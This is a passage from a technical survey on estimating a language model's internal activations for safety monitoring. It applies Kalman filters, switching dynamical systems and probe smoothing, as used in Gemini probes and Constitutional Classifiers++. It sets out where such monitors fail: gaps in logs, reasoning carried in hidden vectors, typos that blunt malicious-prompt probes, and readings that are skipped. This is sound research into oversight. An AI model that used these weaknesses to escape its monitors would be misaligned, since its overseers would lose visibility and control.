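By contrast, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues later proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that two different prompts almost never give a transformer the same activation vector at the last token. The proof treats the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the model's weights. For a network built from sufficiently smooth operations, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on an infinitely thin set of them. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the function isn't zero. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of being in the thin set, and they show that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into it.

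If the last vector identifies the prompt, and the prompt determines every other activation, then a reading at one layer and one position is in principle enough to determine the entire internal state.

The proof, however, assumes exact real numbers, and computers round them. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each contains 65,536 bits, while one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify. For prompts longer than about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must produce the same vector. A probe's score can distinguish far fewer prompts, because a 16-bit score has at most 65,536 values, which is fewer than the number of possible one-token prompts.

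Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in practice. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and the closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. They also tested SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers the prompt one token at a time. Starting at the first position, it tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the recorded vector, then fixes that token and moves to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in 28 seconds on average.

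SIPIT needs the vectors at every position of a layer. Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovery from the last vector alone to future work, so their uniqueness result does not yet give a sparse monitor a recovery method. Noise also limits SIPIT. They prove that it still works if the error in each vector is less than half the distance between the vectors of the two most similar candidate tokens. If the candidates were as close as the closest prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the guarantee would require an error below 0.0005 after the first layer and 0.31 after the last. Later layers therefore seem to tolerate more error, though some of the difference arises because activations tend to grow with depth.

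*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the same distinction by treating a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse in practice. It also notes that several operations inside a transformer map different input vectors to the same output. Uniqueness still holds for real prompts because their tokens occupy only isolated points among all possible input vectors.

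### Recomputing from the log

An operator can recover activations from text much more easily, because running the model again on the complete token log reproduces them almost exactly. Meteorologists can't rerun the atmosphere in this way. The rerun can process the finished text in parallel instead of one token at a time. Small discrepancies remain because computers round after each operation, and different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. These discrepancies can't change the text in the second run, since the log fixes every token.

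To recompute a model's activations, an operator needs a log of everything the model read, including the system prompt, documents, tool results and any reasoning hidden from users. The log should store tokens rather than text, because a tokenizer can split the same text in more than one way, and it should record which version of the weights was running. With such a log, an operator has a reason to estimate activations only if recomputing them costs too much, which the section on cost discusses. Estimation is also useful when the log has gaps or when some of the model's reasoning never becomes text.

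Gaps are hard to fill exactly. Let u be the text before the gap, v the text after it and y the missing tokens. Then

P(y | u, v) ∝ P(y | u) × P(v | u, y).

A language model samples from the first factor whenever it writes. The second factor is the probability of the later text given a particular filling, and computing it requires running the model over that text again for each candidate. A gap of ten tokens has about 10^51 possible fillings. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) shows that, in general, adjusting the probabilities token by token during ordinary left-to-right generation can't produce exact samples in a reasonable amount of time.

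The monitor could approximate the internal state by sampling a few hundred candidate texts for the gap, weighting each by how probable it makes the later text, and computing the activations for the highest-weighted ones, much as a particle filter would. This should work when the missing text is routine, but it would probably fail if the gap contained an attacker's unusual instruction, since none of the samples would resemble it.

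### Predicting one layer from another

An operator who wants to avoid recomputing might read one layer and predict the rest. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear regression from each layer of GPT-2 to each later layer, using 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. Mapping activations from early layers straight to the last one predicted the model's own top token 28% to 45% of the time. This was far better than using the early activations unchanged, but a monitor relying on it would still be wrong about the next token more than half the time.

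Predicting activations works better across fewer layers. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that a fixed map of the incoming activations accounts for 74% of what a typical layer adds to the residual stream. When the researchers replaced one layer's output with the map's prediction and ran the other layers normally, the model chose the same token in a median of 92% of cases. That is a good result for one layer, but a monitor that skipped many layers would have to stay accurate despite the accumulated errors.

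The remaining part may matter more than its size suggests. These maps use only the activations at one position, so they miss whatever attention brings in from elsewhere in the text. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (Quemy, 2026) provides some evidence about this missing part from two small models of 160 and 410 million parameters. When Quemy averaged activations over many contexts, the change from one layer to the next was almost linear, with a nonlinear share of about 3%. For individual activations in the smaller model, the median share was 17%. Averaging removes whatever is specific to a context, but a monitor has to judge one particular conversation.

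Quemy also applied the fitted rule at all twelve layers in a row, adding fresh random noise at each. The simulated averages were less spread out than the real ones, with about half the real spread in the middle of the network. When each simulated token instead kept the sequence of errors from one real token, the spread was 0.93 to 1.19 times the real one at every layer but the last. The errors at successive layers are evidently related, so a Kalman filter that treated them as independent process noise would miscalculate its uncertainty. Its designer would need to add the persistent part of the error to the state.

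A smaller model from the same family could also serve as the surrogate. In *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026) ran the same text through two models and fitted linear maps to predict the larger model's keys and values from the smaller one, using 500 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Keys and values are the vectors that attention layers store for each token for later tokens to use. With Qwen3's 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models, a single layer of the smaller model explained 56% of the variance in the larger model's keys and 32% in its values. Several layers together explained 79% and 65%.

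Heo and colleagues then let the large model continue from the predicted vectors instead of its own. This pair kept 98% of the large model's accuracy, averaged over five benchmarks. Results for the six pairs they tested varied widely:

| Small to large model | Average accuracy kept | Accuracy kept on GSM8K (multi-step arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B to 32B | 98% | 96% |
| Qwen3, 8B to 32B | 88% | 69% |
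| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 73% | 18% |
| Ministral 3, 3B to 8B | 76% | 37% |
| Ministral 3, 3B to 14B | 44% | 3% |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 42% | 2% |

Some of these averages make the method look better than it is, because a model can score well above zero on multiple-choice questions by guessing. Guessing rarely works on multi-step arithmetic, and most pairs' scores dropped sharply there. An estimate good enough for choosing the most likely ending to a story may therefore be useless for following a long piece of reasoning, where a safety team would most want a monitor.

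The share of variance explained poorly predicted which pairs would work. Over 12 evaluations, its correlation with the accuracy kept on one benchmark was −0.20. A measure of similarity between the attention layers' outputs had a correlation of 0.57, although 12 evaluations are too few to estimate either figure precisely. Heo and colleagues conclude that the location of the errors matters more than their size. On the difficult pairs, a nonlinear map improved results on one benchmark by up to 37 percentage points, largely by moving errors into directions that don't affect attention. Developers of monitoring surrogates should therefore measure error along the directions that the probes read, instead of averaging it over the whole vector.

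More powerful methods don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) trained a diffusion model, which generates data by starting from noise and removing it in steps, to produce the third-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B directly from the input tokens. They then ran the remaining layers as usual. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.47 to 135.64. Even with only four denoising steps, the combined system ran at 28% of the original speed, so running the three layers themselves would have been faster as well as exact.

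### Generative models of activations

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model on one billion residual-stream vectors to learn which activations are normal for a language model. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, but strong steering tends to make the text incoherent. Passing the steered activations through the diffusion model made the text less incoherent. They also used the diffusion model's internal features as probes. Across 113 classification tasks, the best single feature had an average AUROC of 0.87 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.82 for the best single neuron in the language model.

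They tested whether the diffusion model could restore noisy activations, which is the closest they came to filling in unread ones. They blended each activation equally with noise, used the diffusion model to remove the noise, and substituted the restored vectors into the language model. This raised the language model's loss by only 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder, a common tool that rebuilds activations from a small set of learned features. But the noisy vectors still contained a trace of the original in every entry, which an unread vector does not provide.

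Luo and colleagues' model also lacks the covariances between read and unread activations that a filter would need. It treats each token's vector separately, mostly from one middle layer. A version trained on all 16 layers of a smaller model still generates a vector for only one specified layer at a time, so it doesn't represent how, say, layers 5 and 12 vary together. The model also ignores the conversation, so using it as a starting point for estimation would resemble using the fixed error statistics that ECMWF relied on before 2011. Luo and colleagues list modelling several tokens together and conditioning on other information among the possible extensions. A model that did both, and also modelled layers jointly, could estimate the likely values of unread activations from the ones a monitor has read.

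### Recurrent models

Some language models have a state in the classical sense. Mamba, the best-known example, replaces attention with layers that update a state of fixed size at every token. In the notation of the previous section, with x(t) as the state and u(t) as the layer's input, each layer computes

x(t) = A(t) x(t−1) + B(t) u(t)

y(t) = H(t) x(t) + D(t) u(t).

This state stays the same size, whereas a transformer's stored keys and values grow with every token. A monitor could save one copy of the state, discard the earlier log and still recompute everything that followed. Nosrati and colleagues identify models with this kind of state as the ones whose internals engineers can analyse directly for observability and stability.

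The matrices depend on the input, so the rank test for constant matrices doesn't apply directly. The engineer has to stack H(1), H(2)A(2), H(3)A(3)A(2) and so on for a particular text, and a state that is observable during one conversation may not be during another. If a token causes the layer to multiply a stored quantity by 0.01, later outputs contain almost no information about its earlier value.

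This forgetting helps a monitor. If a monitor joins a conversation late with a wrong estimate of the state and then computes the same updates as the model, the multiplication by 0.01 also shrinks the error in its estimate. The lowest layer's inputs are the tokens themselves, so the estimate of its state should approach the true state without any sensor readings. Higher layers take their inputs from the layers below, so their estimates would become accurate only after the estimates for those layers had. Mabrok and Zafari found a strong bias towards recent tokens in three Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which suggests that old errors would fade. However, they measured each token's influence on later states and outputs, and did not try to estimate a state.

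### Reasoning in continuous vectors

A model can also reason without producing text, by feeding a vector back into its input instead of a token. Liu and colleagues' second theorem proves that some models of this kind are neither observable nor reconstructible. They construct a model whose internal vectors stay within a bounded region and whose visible output is the same everywhere in that region, so the state can change from step to step without changing what the observer sees.

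The theorem proves only that such models can exist, and it requires that the observer see less than the model feeds back. An observer who could read each vector as it re-entered the window would know the whole window after C steps, just as with tokens. Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B carried a hidden vector, built from the model's most probable tokens, from each step to the next. The observer knew the starting point but not how many tokens, from 1 to 20, went into the vector. Up to about 80% of the possible settings gave the same text with GPT-2, and about 30% with LLaMA-2-7B. Neither model had been trained to work this way, so the result is weak evidence about models that have.

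An operator is in a better position than these results suggest. If the computation is deterministic, the weights and the original input still determine every vector, so the operator can recompute them by running the model again. Rounding matters more than it does with a text log, where each recorded token restores the exact input for the next step. In a chain of vectors, a rounding error at one step enters the next input and may grow. Any random noise that the model adds along the way is also lost unless the software recorded it.

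The operator could save the vectors themselves. At 16 bits per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers takes 8 kilobytes, compared with two or three bytes for a token. If that takes too much storage, saving every tenth vector would keep rounding errors from building up for more than ten steps, and a filter would only have to estimate the changes caused by random noise between saved vectors.

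## Can a model's hidden states be forecast?

Between readings, a filter relies on its forecast. In the worked example, the forecasting rule came from physics. The only exact rule for a language model's activations is the model itself, and running it a second time would use the computation the filter is meant to save. Researchers have therefore used recorded activations to fit approximate rules that need less computation.

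### Layers, tokens and sentences

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes a language model as a system with three clocks, which count layers, training steps and generated tokens. The training clock doesn't matter for runtime monitoring because the weights stay fixed while the model generates text.

Forecasting across layers means predicting, for example, a token's activations at layer 20 from those at layer 10, as the linear maps in the previous section did. The monitor then doesn't have to read every layer, but each forecast applies only to that token. A runtime filter mostly has to carry its estimate from one token to later ones, so it needs forecasts across tokens or, in longer steps, across sentences.

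A model's hidden states are hard to forecast because the software picks each new token partly at random, and users and tools add text that no surrogate could predict. A single hidden vector also doesn't capture the whole state, which, as Farid notes, is the entire context. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Chaos in reason* after measuring distances between single hidden vectors. The distances were noisy and often a poor guide to differences in meaning, so the researchers compared windows of 16 tokens. A rule that predicts the next vector from the current one has to treat everything else in the context as noise.

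### Forecasting the next sentence

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) tried to forecast activations from one sentence to the next. They recorded the final-layer residual vector at the end of each sentence as eight open models, from Gemma-2B to Llama-2-70B, answered benchmark questions step by step. This gave about 9,800 trajectories and 40,000 transitions between sentences. They removed transitions in which the vector barely moved.

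The vectors contain thousands of numbers, so Carson and Reisizadeh used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The 40 leading directions held about half of the variance. They first fitted one linear rule to all the transitions,

h(t+1) ≈ A h(t) + c,

where h(t) is the vector after sentence t. Its R², the share of the variance that a forecast explains, was about 0.51. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

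The rule's errors formed several clusters, which suggested that different rules might apply at different times. Carson and Reisizadeh therefore fitted a switching linear dynamical system:

h(t+1) = h(t) + V(M_z Vᵀh(t) + b_z) + ε(t).

Here Vᵀ reduces the vector to 40 coordinates and V converts the result back. The regime z is a number from 1 to 4. Each regime has its own matrix M_z, constant b_z and noise, and a table gives the probability of moving from each regime to every other. Because the regime is hidden, the fitting algorithm alternates between estimating how probable each regime was at each sentence and refitting the rules with those probabilities as weights.

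The system makes a forecast by averaging the regimes' predictions, weighted by their probabilities. If regime 1 has probability 0.7 and predicts a change of +2 along some direction, and regime 2 has probability 0.3 and predicts −1, the forecast is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. Neither regime predicts that value, so a monitor should keep the separate probabilities as well as the average.

With four regimes, R² on new trajectories rose to about 0.68. In a separate comparison with simplified versions, the full system scored 0.74. The score fell to 0.58 without switching, to 0.60 without the reduction to 40 dimensions, and to 0.35 when each regime could only add a constant, regardless of the current state.

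Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the regimes correspond to phases of reasoning, such as breaking a problem down or putting an answer together. But they pooled data from eight models and several tasks, so some regimes could instead reflect differences between the models or tasks.

It is also unclear how much of the gain from switching would remain at runtime. The paper's forecasting formula uses regime probabilities based on the states seen so far, but its appendix computes them from the whole trajectory, including the state to be forecast. If the reported R² relies on the appendix's version, the switching system used information about the future that the single linear rule lacked and a runtime monitor could not have. The paper also removes small transitions, which a monitor could not do because it can't know in advance which sentences will barely change the activations.

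Most importantly for data assimilation, each forecast started from the fully observed current state. The experiment therefore tested a filter's forecast step but not its ability to reconstruct unread activations from partial readings. Forecasts would also get worse if a monitor skipped sentences. For a single variable that follows one linear rule with steady noise, an R² of 0.68 after one step becomes 0.46 after two and 0.15 after five. Some combinations of activations probably persist longer than this, and others fade sooner.

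### Do fitted rules transfer?

A developer would like to fit a surrogate once and reuse it. Carson and Reisizadeh fitted switching systems to one model on one task, then measured R² on the 40 retained dimensions for other combinations of model and task.

| Test | R² for the next state |
|---|---|
| Same model, same task | 0.69–0.74 |
| Same model, different task | 0.60–0.66 |
| Different model family, same task | 0.33–0.48 |
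| Different model family, different task | 0.28–0.37 |

For example, the system fitted to Llama-2-70B on GSM8K scored 0.73 on the same model and task, but 0.37 on Mistral-7B answering StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. The figures in the top row are probably too high, because the researchers seem to have tested those systems on the same trajectories they used to fit them. The results across model families are also hard to interpret, because different models have vectors of different lengths with unrelated coordinates, and Carson and Reisizadeh do not explain how they matched them. A developer could probably reuse a surrogate for new tasks with a modest loss of accuracy, but would probably have to refit it for each new model.

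### Forecasting a change of belief

In a second experiment, Carson and Reisizadeh tried to forecast future behaviour. They led Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B through dialogues of about 50 steps on twelve misinformation themes, including health myths and conspiracy theories. Some dialogues were neutral, and others contained prompts meant to push the model towards a false claim. At each step the researchers asked the model whether the claim was true, and computed a belief score:

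P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

In most dialogues, the belief score either stayed near 0 or rose sharply to near 1. The researchers fitted a system with three regimes and trained a small neural network to convert activations into belief scores. Together, the system and the network predicted whether the final score would be above 0.5 with an accuracy of 0.88 for Llama-2-70B and 0.85 for Gemma-7B.

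It is hard to tell how much better this is than simpler methods, because the text and the results table give different figures for them. In the text, a single linear rule predicts the next state with an R² of about 0.45, and a recurrent neural network does so with 0.57 to 0.58. In the table, the figures are 0.33 to 0.35 and 0.46 to 0.48. The simpler methods predict the final belief with an accuracy of 0.62 to 0.78 in the text and 0.52 to 0.68 in the table.

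Carson and Reisizadeh also don't report how early in a dialogue they made the forecast, or how often the model eventually accepted the claim. They generated neutral and manipulative dialogues in pairs, so a method that only recognised the manipulative prompts might have predicted many of the outcomes.

### Regimes in reasoning models

In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) fitted similar switching systems to four pairs of models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each pair was a base model and a version trained further in step-by-step reasoning. They also used one step per sentence, but compressed the activations with a neural network trained to place neighbouring sentences close together and unrelated ones far apart.

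Forecasts were better with several regimes than with one, and most of the improvement came from the first few. The reasoning models effectively used about five or six regimes on average. They stayed in the same regime from one sentence to the next 77% to 82% of the time, so a typical stay lasted four to six sentences. A filter could therefore combine readings from several sentences to work out the current regime.

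Such a filter stores only the probabilities of the current regime, which is enough only if earlier regimes contain no further information about the next one. Harrasse and colleagues tested this by comparing transitions over one sentence with transitions over two. Suppose a model in regime 1 stays there with probability 0.8, and a model in regime 2 moves to regime 1 with probability 0.3. If only the current regime matters, a model that starts in regime 1 has a probability of

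0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

of being in regime 1 two sentences later. If the real frequency were very different, the history would matter too.

Sequences from the reasoning models came much closer to this prediction than scrambled control sequences did. For most of the reasoning models, a longer memory did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. However, the algorithm that assigned the regimes was built on the assumption that only the current regime matters, which may explain some of the agreement.

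Repetition loops, in which a language model writes the same phrase over and over, are a case where history does matter. Farid shows that the probability of continuing the loop at a given token is

1 / (1 + Σ e^(−Δ/T)).

Here Δ is the gap between the model's score for the repeating token and its score for an alternative, and the sum runs over all alternatives. T is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice is. With one alternative, a gap of 2 and a temperature of 1, the model continues with probability 0.88 at each token and completes a ten-token phrase 28% of the time. In the loops Farid measured in GPT-2 and Pythia, the gap grew with each repetition and then levelled off. The chance of escape therefore depended on how long the loop had lasted, which a fixed table of transition probabilities can't represent.

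Harrasse and colleagues also shuffled the sentences to check whether the regimes depend on the order of the reasoning. The regimes became much shorter, and the switching system forecast less accurately than a single linear rule. The researchers still found the difference between base and reasoning models when they considered only problems that both had solved, and when they stopped training the compression network on neighbouring sentences.

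The regimes also helped somewhat to predict whether a solution would be correct. Harrasse and colleagues gave each regime a value based on how often solutions that passed through it had succeeded. They then had a model begin four solutions, stopped each after at most a quarter of its token budget, and continued the most promising one along with some new attempts. Compared with self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from several solutions, this method raised accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, with an average gain of 4.5 percentage points across all 12.

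The largest gain was 12.5 points, but the self-consistency result in that case had a standard deviation of 21.7 points. The experiment did not include the 32-billion-parameter models. It also combined the regimes with other scores and fresh attempts, so it doesn't show how much the regimes contributed on their own.

All these results come from written reasoning about mathematics and general knowledge. Harrasse and colleagues make no claim about tool use, agents working on long tasks or reasoning without visible steps. A safety team would particularly want a monitor in those situations, but nobody has yet shown that the same few regimes appear there.

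### Linear rules and Koopman methods

The basic Kalman filter requires linear dynamics. Koopman methods are meant to meet this requirement by having the filter track functions of the state that change linearly. For example, the rule x(t+1) = x(t)² is nonlinear, but the logarithm of x simply doubles at each step, so a filter could track the logarithm with a linear rule. Complicated systems may need infinitely many such functions. Dynamic mode decomposition is a practical approximation that uses many pairs of successive states to fit the one matrix that best maps each state to the next. Engineers sometimes add squares, products or other functions of the state before fitting.

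Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, applied this method across layers in seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. They fitted one matrix per topic to all the layer transitions and predicted each layer's activations from the true activations of the previous layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, R² was about 0.99 in the middle layers, slightly negative for the first transition, and 0.73 for the last.

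The figure of 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because each layer adds only a small update to the residual stream. On five topics, the fitted matrix had an average error of 19.0% of the vector's length. Forecasting no change gave an error of 24.5%, so the matrix reduced the error by about 22%. An error of 24.5% at a single layer corresponds to an R² of 0.94 on Kayal and Dashti's measure. Evaluations of a surrogate should therefore include a forecast of no change as a baseline. Carson and Reisizadeh do not report that comparison for sentences.

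When Kayal and Dashti made their method more flexible by adding nonlinear functions of the state, the error rose to at least 64%. This doesn't mean that the layers are linear. Quemy reduced the averaged activations of two small models to 16 dimensions and found that a rule with squares and products predicted every layer transition better than a linear one.

Much of the nonlinear rule's advantage was an artefact of reducing the dimensions. Quemy constructed artificial data that followed an exactly linear rule in all 768 dimensions. After reduction, the nonlinear rule outperformed the linear one at every transition, by 88% of its margin on the real data. Dropping dimensions can therefore make a linear system look nonlinear. This may partly explain the regimes that Carson and Reisizadeh found in 40 dimensions, although they also saw several clusters in the errors of the full vectors.

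Quemy's results also show that how a surrogate models noise matters. A linear rule that allowed errors in different dimensions to be correlated gave better probabilities at eight of twelve transitions than a more accurate nonlinear rule that treated the errors as independent. A filter's corrections depend on these correlations, so a developer should not choose a surrogate by its average error alone.

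The closest Koopman study of steps across tokens is *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (Wilson and Akrout, 2026). It used a separate embedding model to convert each token of a finished text into a vector, rather than using the activations of the model that wrote the text. Wilson and Akrout fitted one linear rule to the vectors of accurate texts and another to those of texts with false statements. They classified a new text by checking which rule better predicted its sequence of vectors.

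On HaluEval, a set of correct and hallucinated summaries, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on true and false texts) ranged from 80% to 99% depending on the embedding model. On FELM, which has labels for individual sentences in several domains, it was 64% to 68%, about the same as GPT-4's 67%. The best HaluEval result used an embedding model in which each token's vector also depends on later tokens, so that version could not run while the text was being written. Rules fitted to one embedding model mostly worked little better than guessing on another. These results concern whether text is accurate and don't show that anyone can forecast a language model's activations from token to token.

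### Do small differences grow or fade?

A filter's estimate is always slightly wrong, so its designer needs to know how small errors change from step to step. The usual measure is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate of exponential growth per step. With an exponent of 0.1, an error of 0.001 grows to 1 after ln(1000)/0.1, or about 69 steps. A system is chaotic if small differences grow exponentially while the state stays within bounds. According to Farid, nobody has measured the Lyapunov exponent for ordinary text generation.

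Jaca and colleagues tried to estimate how quickly small differences between hidden states grow in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They added tiny random changes to the vectors representing a prompt and always chose the most probable next token, so that only those changes could make the outputs differ. In about 90% of pairs of runs, the text was identical at first, and the distance between the hidden states could even shrink. Then one token differed, and the hidden states soon moved apart. Because the distance grew in jumps, exponential curves generally fitted it poorly.

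They also limited how far back attention could reach. With windows of intermediate length, the two runs never separated, because the altered prompt dropped out of the window while the generated text was still identical. When the window was long enough to keep including the prompt, the runs separated after a delay. Attention therefore preserved the disturbance until it changed a token.

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) introduced typing errors into prompts for three models, kept the later text the same, and compared the activations with those for the clean prompts. At the mistyped token, the hidden vector rotated by 43° to 56° on average. The effect dropped below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens and continued to fade slowly. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single mistyped letter still rotated the vector at the end of the prompt, ten tokens later, by 4.7°. For comparison,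 the end vectors of different prompts were 34.6° apart on average.

The effect was large enough to disrupt a probe that read only the last position. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a probe for malicious prompts caught 97.4% of them in clean text, but only 85.4% when messages contained about three small errors each, many close to the end. David and colleagues recovered almost all of this loss by running a short fixed text after the message, in a side computation that users don't see, and reading the probe there. In a filter, readings near such errors should have a larger noise variance and therefore less weight.

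A typo changes the meaning very little, so the effect of an important word might last much longer. The effects of several disturbances can also add up. With two typos 15 or 25 tokens apart, the difference after the second was 1.8 to 2 times as large as with only one typo.

Models that feed vectors back into themselves may be less stable than models that write text. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studied models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters that received a weighted average of possible next tokens instead of one chosen token. The same model could settle into a repeating cycle or behave chaotically, depending on the temperature and a steering vector. In the chaotic cases, the Lyapunov exponents were positive when measured over limited periods.

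Tiny rounding differences were enough to make chaotic runs diverge. When Jones changed only how the computer grouped requests into batches, the text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic runs of the smallest model, but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones. This supports saving some of the vectors instead of relying on recomputing them. Jones's models had a fixed prompt and received only the latest vector, and he notes that ordinary sampled generation with a growing context is a different system.

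### Why chaos alone does not defeat a filter

Data assimilation works even though weather is chaotic, because new readings keep correcting the errors that grow. For example, in a system with two unrelated variables, x and y, an error in x doubles at each step and an error in y halves. A sensor measures x with a noise variance of 1, and there is no process noise.

Doubling an error quadruples its variance. The filter settles into a cycle in which the variance of x is 3 just before each reading and

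3 × 1/(3 + 1) = 0.75

just after it. The next step quadruples 0.75 to 3, and the cycle repeats. The estimate stays accurate indefinitely, although two copies of the system that started almost together would soon be far apart. Nobody has to measure y, because its errors shrink without any help.

If the sensor measured only y, the variance of x would grow about a millionfold in ten steps. The monitor therefore needs readings that respond to the growing directions, and it can skip the shrinking ones. It also has to take readings often enough. With one reading of x every five steps, the variance would be just under 1 after each reading but climb to 1,023 before the next.

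These calculations assume that errors stay small enough for a linear rule to describe their growth. A linear rule was a good approximation for small disturbances across the layers of the model that Jaca and colleagues studied, since doubling the initial disturbance almost exactly doubled the resulting disturbance in the middle layers. The approximation fails across tokens when a small difference changes which token the model picks.

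The monitor can see the real model's tokens. If it feeds each one to its surrogate, both models process the same text. The experiments with typos suggest that many errors in the estimated activations would then fade, although nobody has tested this with a surrogate. A monitor that forecasts future behaviour can't do this because the later tokens don't exist yet, so it would have to account for several possible continuations and give a probability for each outcome.

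A monitor that reads only tokens also can't detect a difference that has not yet affected the text, such as the hidden vector that Liu and colleagues found for GPT-2. To detect such a difference before the text changes, the monitor would need a probe that responds to the relevant direction in the activations.

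## What have filters run on model readings achieved?

Researchers have run filters on language models, though on a smaller problem than reconstructing activations. Each filter keeps a running estimate of one hidden variable, such as whether the model will solve a problem correctly, and updates it at every step with a reading from a probe, a grading model or the text itself. Filtering has often produced better probabilities than a plain average, but it has seldom ranked cases much better unless the researchers also gave it more informative readings.

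### A filter with two states

The simplest filter of this kind assumes that the model is always in one of two states, here safe or unsafe. Suppose a safe model becomes unsafe with probability 0.02 at each step, and an unsafe one becomes safe again with probability 0.10. A probe raises an alarm with probability 0.6 if the model is unsafe and 0.1 if it is safe. The monitor starts with a probability of 0.10 that the model is unsafe.

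As in the Kalman filter, the forecast comes first. The model could have been unsafe and stayed so, or it could have just become unsafe:

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.108.

Then the probe raises an alarm. Bayes' rule weights each state by how probable an alarm is in that state:

(0.108 × 0.6) / (0.108 × 0.6 + 0.892 × 0.1) = 0.0648 / 0.154 = 0.42.

One alarm has raised the belief from 0.10 to 0.42. The forecast for the next step is 0.39, and a second alarm at that step would raise the belief to 0.79. If the step after that has no alarm, the belief falls to 0.53. It doesn't fall further because an unsafe model also produces no alarm 40% of the time.

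The calculation is shorter in odds, the probability of unsafe divided by the probability of safe. After the forecast, an alarm multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and silence multiplies them by 0.4/0.9 = 0.44. Because the model can change state, old evidence counts for less over time. Alarms at every step therefore raise the belief to 0.98 and no higher, and continued silence lowers it to about 0.015. If the model could never change state, the factors would accumulate, and a long enough run of alarms would bring the belief arbitrarily close to 1.

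The calculation depends on four assumed probabilities, which a developer has to estimate from labelled examples. It also treats the two alarms as independent evidence, so the belief rises too fast if neighbouring readings share the same errors.

### Why a running average is a filter

Many probes produce a score instead of an alarm, and the property they measure may drift gradually. The simplest model of this has one state variable, which changes a little at random between steps, and a sensor that reads it with noise:

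x(t+1) = x(t) + η(t)

y(t) = x(t) + ε(t).

The forecast is just the previous estimate, so the Kalman update becomes

x_a(t) = K y(t) + (1 − K) x_a(t−1).

If K is constant, this is an exponential moving average in which the newest reading has weight K. And K does become constant. Each step adds the process variance Q to the uncertainty, each reading removes some of it, and eventually the two balance. At that point

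K² = (Q/R)(1 − K),

where R is the sensor's noise variance. If Q/R is 0.01, K settles at about 0.095, and a reading loses half its weight in about seven steps. A single token with a score of 10 among zeros raises the average to only 0.95, but sixteen such tokens in a row raise it to 8.0. If Q is 0, so that the property never changes, K keeps falling. It is 1/t at the t-th reading, which gives the ordinary average of all readings so far.

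A monitor that smooths its probe scores in this way is running a simple filter. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes one for Google's Gemini models that starts from zero, gives each new token's score a weight of 0.5 and takes the highest value the running average reaches. By the formula above, a weight of 0.5 is right if Q/R is 0.5, meaning that the property's typical change from one token to the next is about 70% as large as the probe's typical error. The latest five tokens carry 97% of the weight in the average. Because the monitor takes the highest value, its result indicates whether the text looked harmful at any point, whereas a filter's current estimate would fall again once the text stopped looking harmful.

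Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* smooths its probe's scores so that one token with a misleadingly high score doesn't cause the monitor to flag a whole harmless reply. During training, the raw scores were averaged over a sliding window of 16 tokens. At runtime, the monitor uses an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens instead of the last 16. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract dangerous information, probes trained with smoothing let fewer attacks through than probes trained without it. A loss function that emphasised the most suspicious tokens also helped, and the two together worked best. But this comparison varied the training, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the runtime average. The best probe read every layer at every token. Probes that read fewer layers performed worse, so smoothing over time evidently did not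 make up for the missing layers.

*AERIC* (2026), a monitor for conversations with only implicit harm, also uses a moving average. It compresses the current hidden state to 128 numbers, computes three scores from these numbers and a stored summary of the prompt, and smooths the result.

A full Kalman filter would behave differently from these averages when the readings are irregular. In the example with Q/R = 0.01, if the monitor skips nine tokens and reads the tenth, the filter raises the weight of that reading from 0.095 to 0.16, since the property has had more time to change. If a typing error quadruples the noise variance of one reading, the filter lowers its weight to 0.026. A fixed moving average does neither, and it gives no estimate of its uncertainty. A monitor that saved computation by skipping tokens would need both adjustments. The experiments in the rest of this section took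 readings at every step, so they don't test this advantage.

### Predicting whether an answer will be correct

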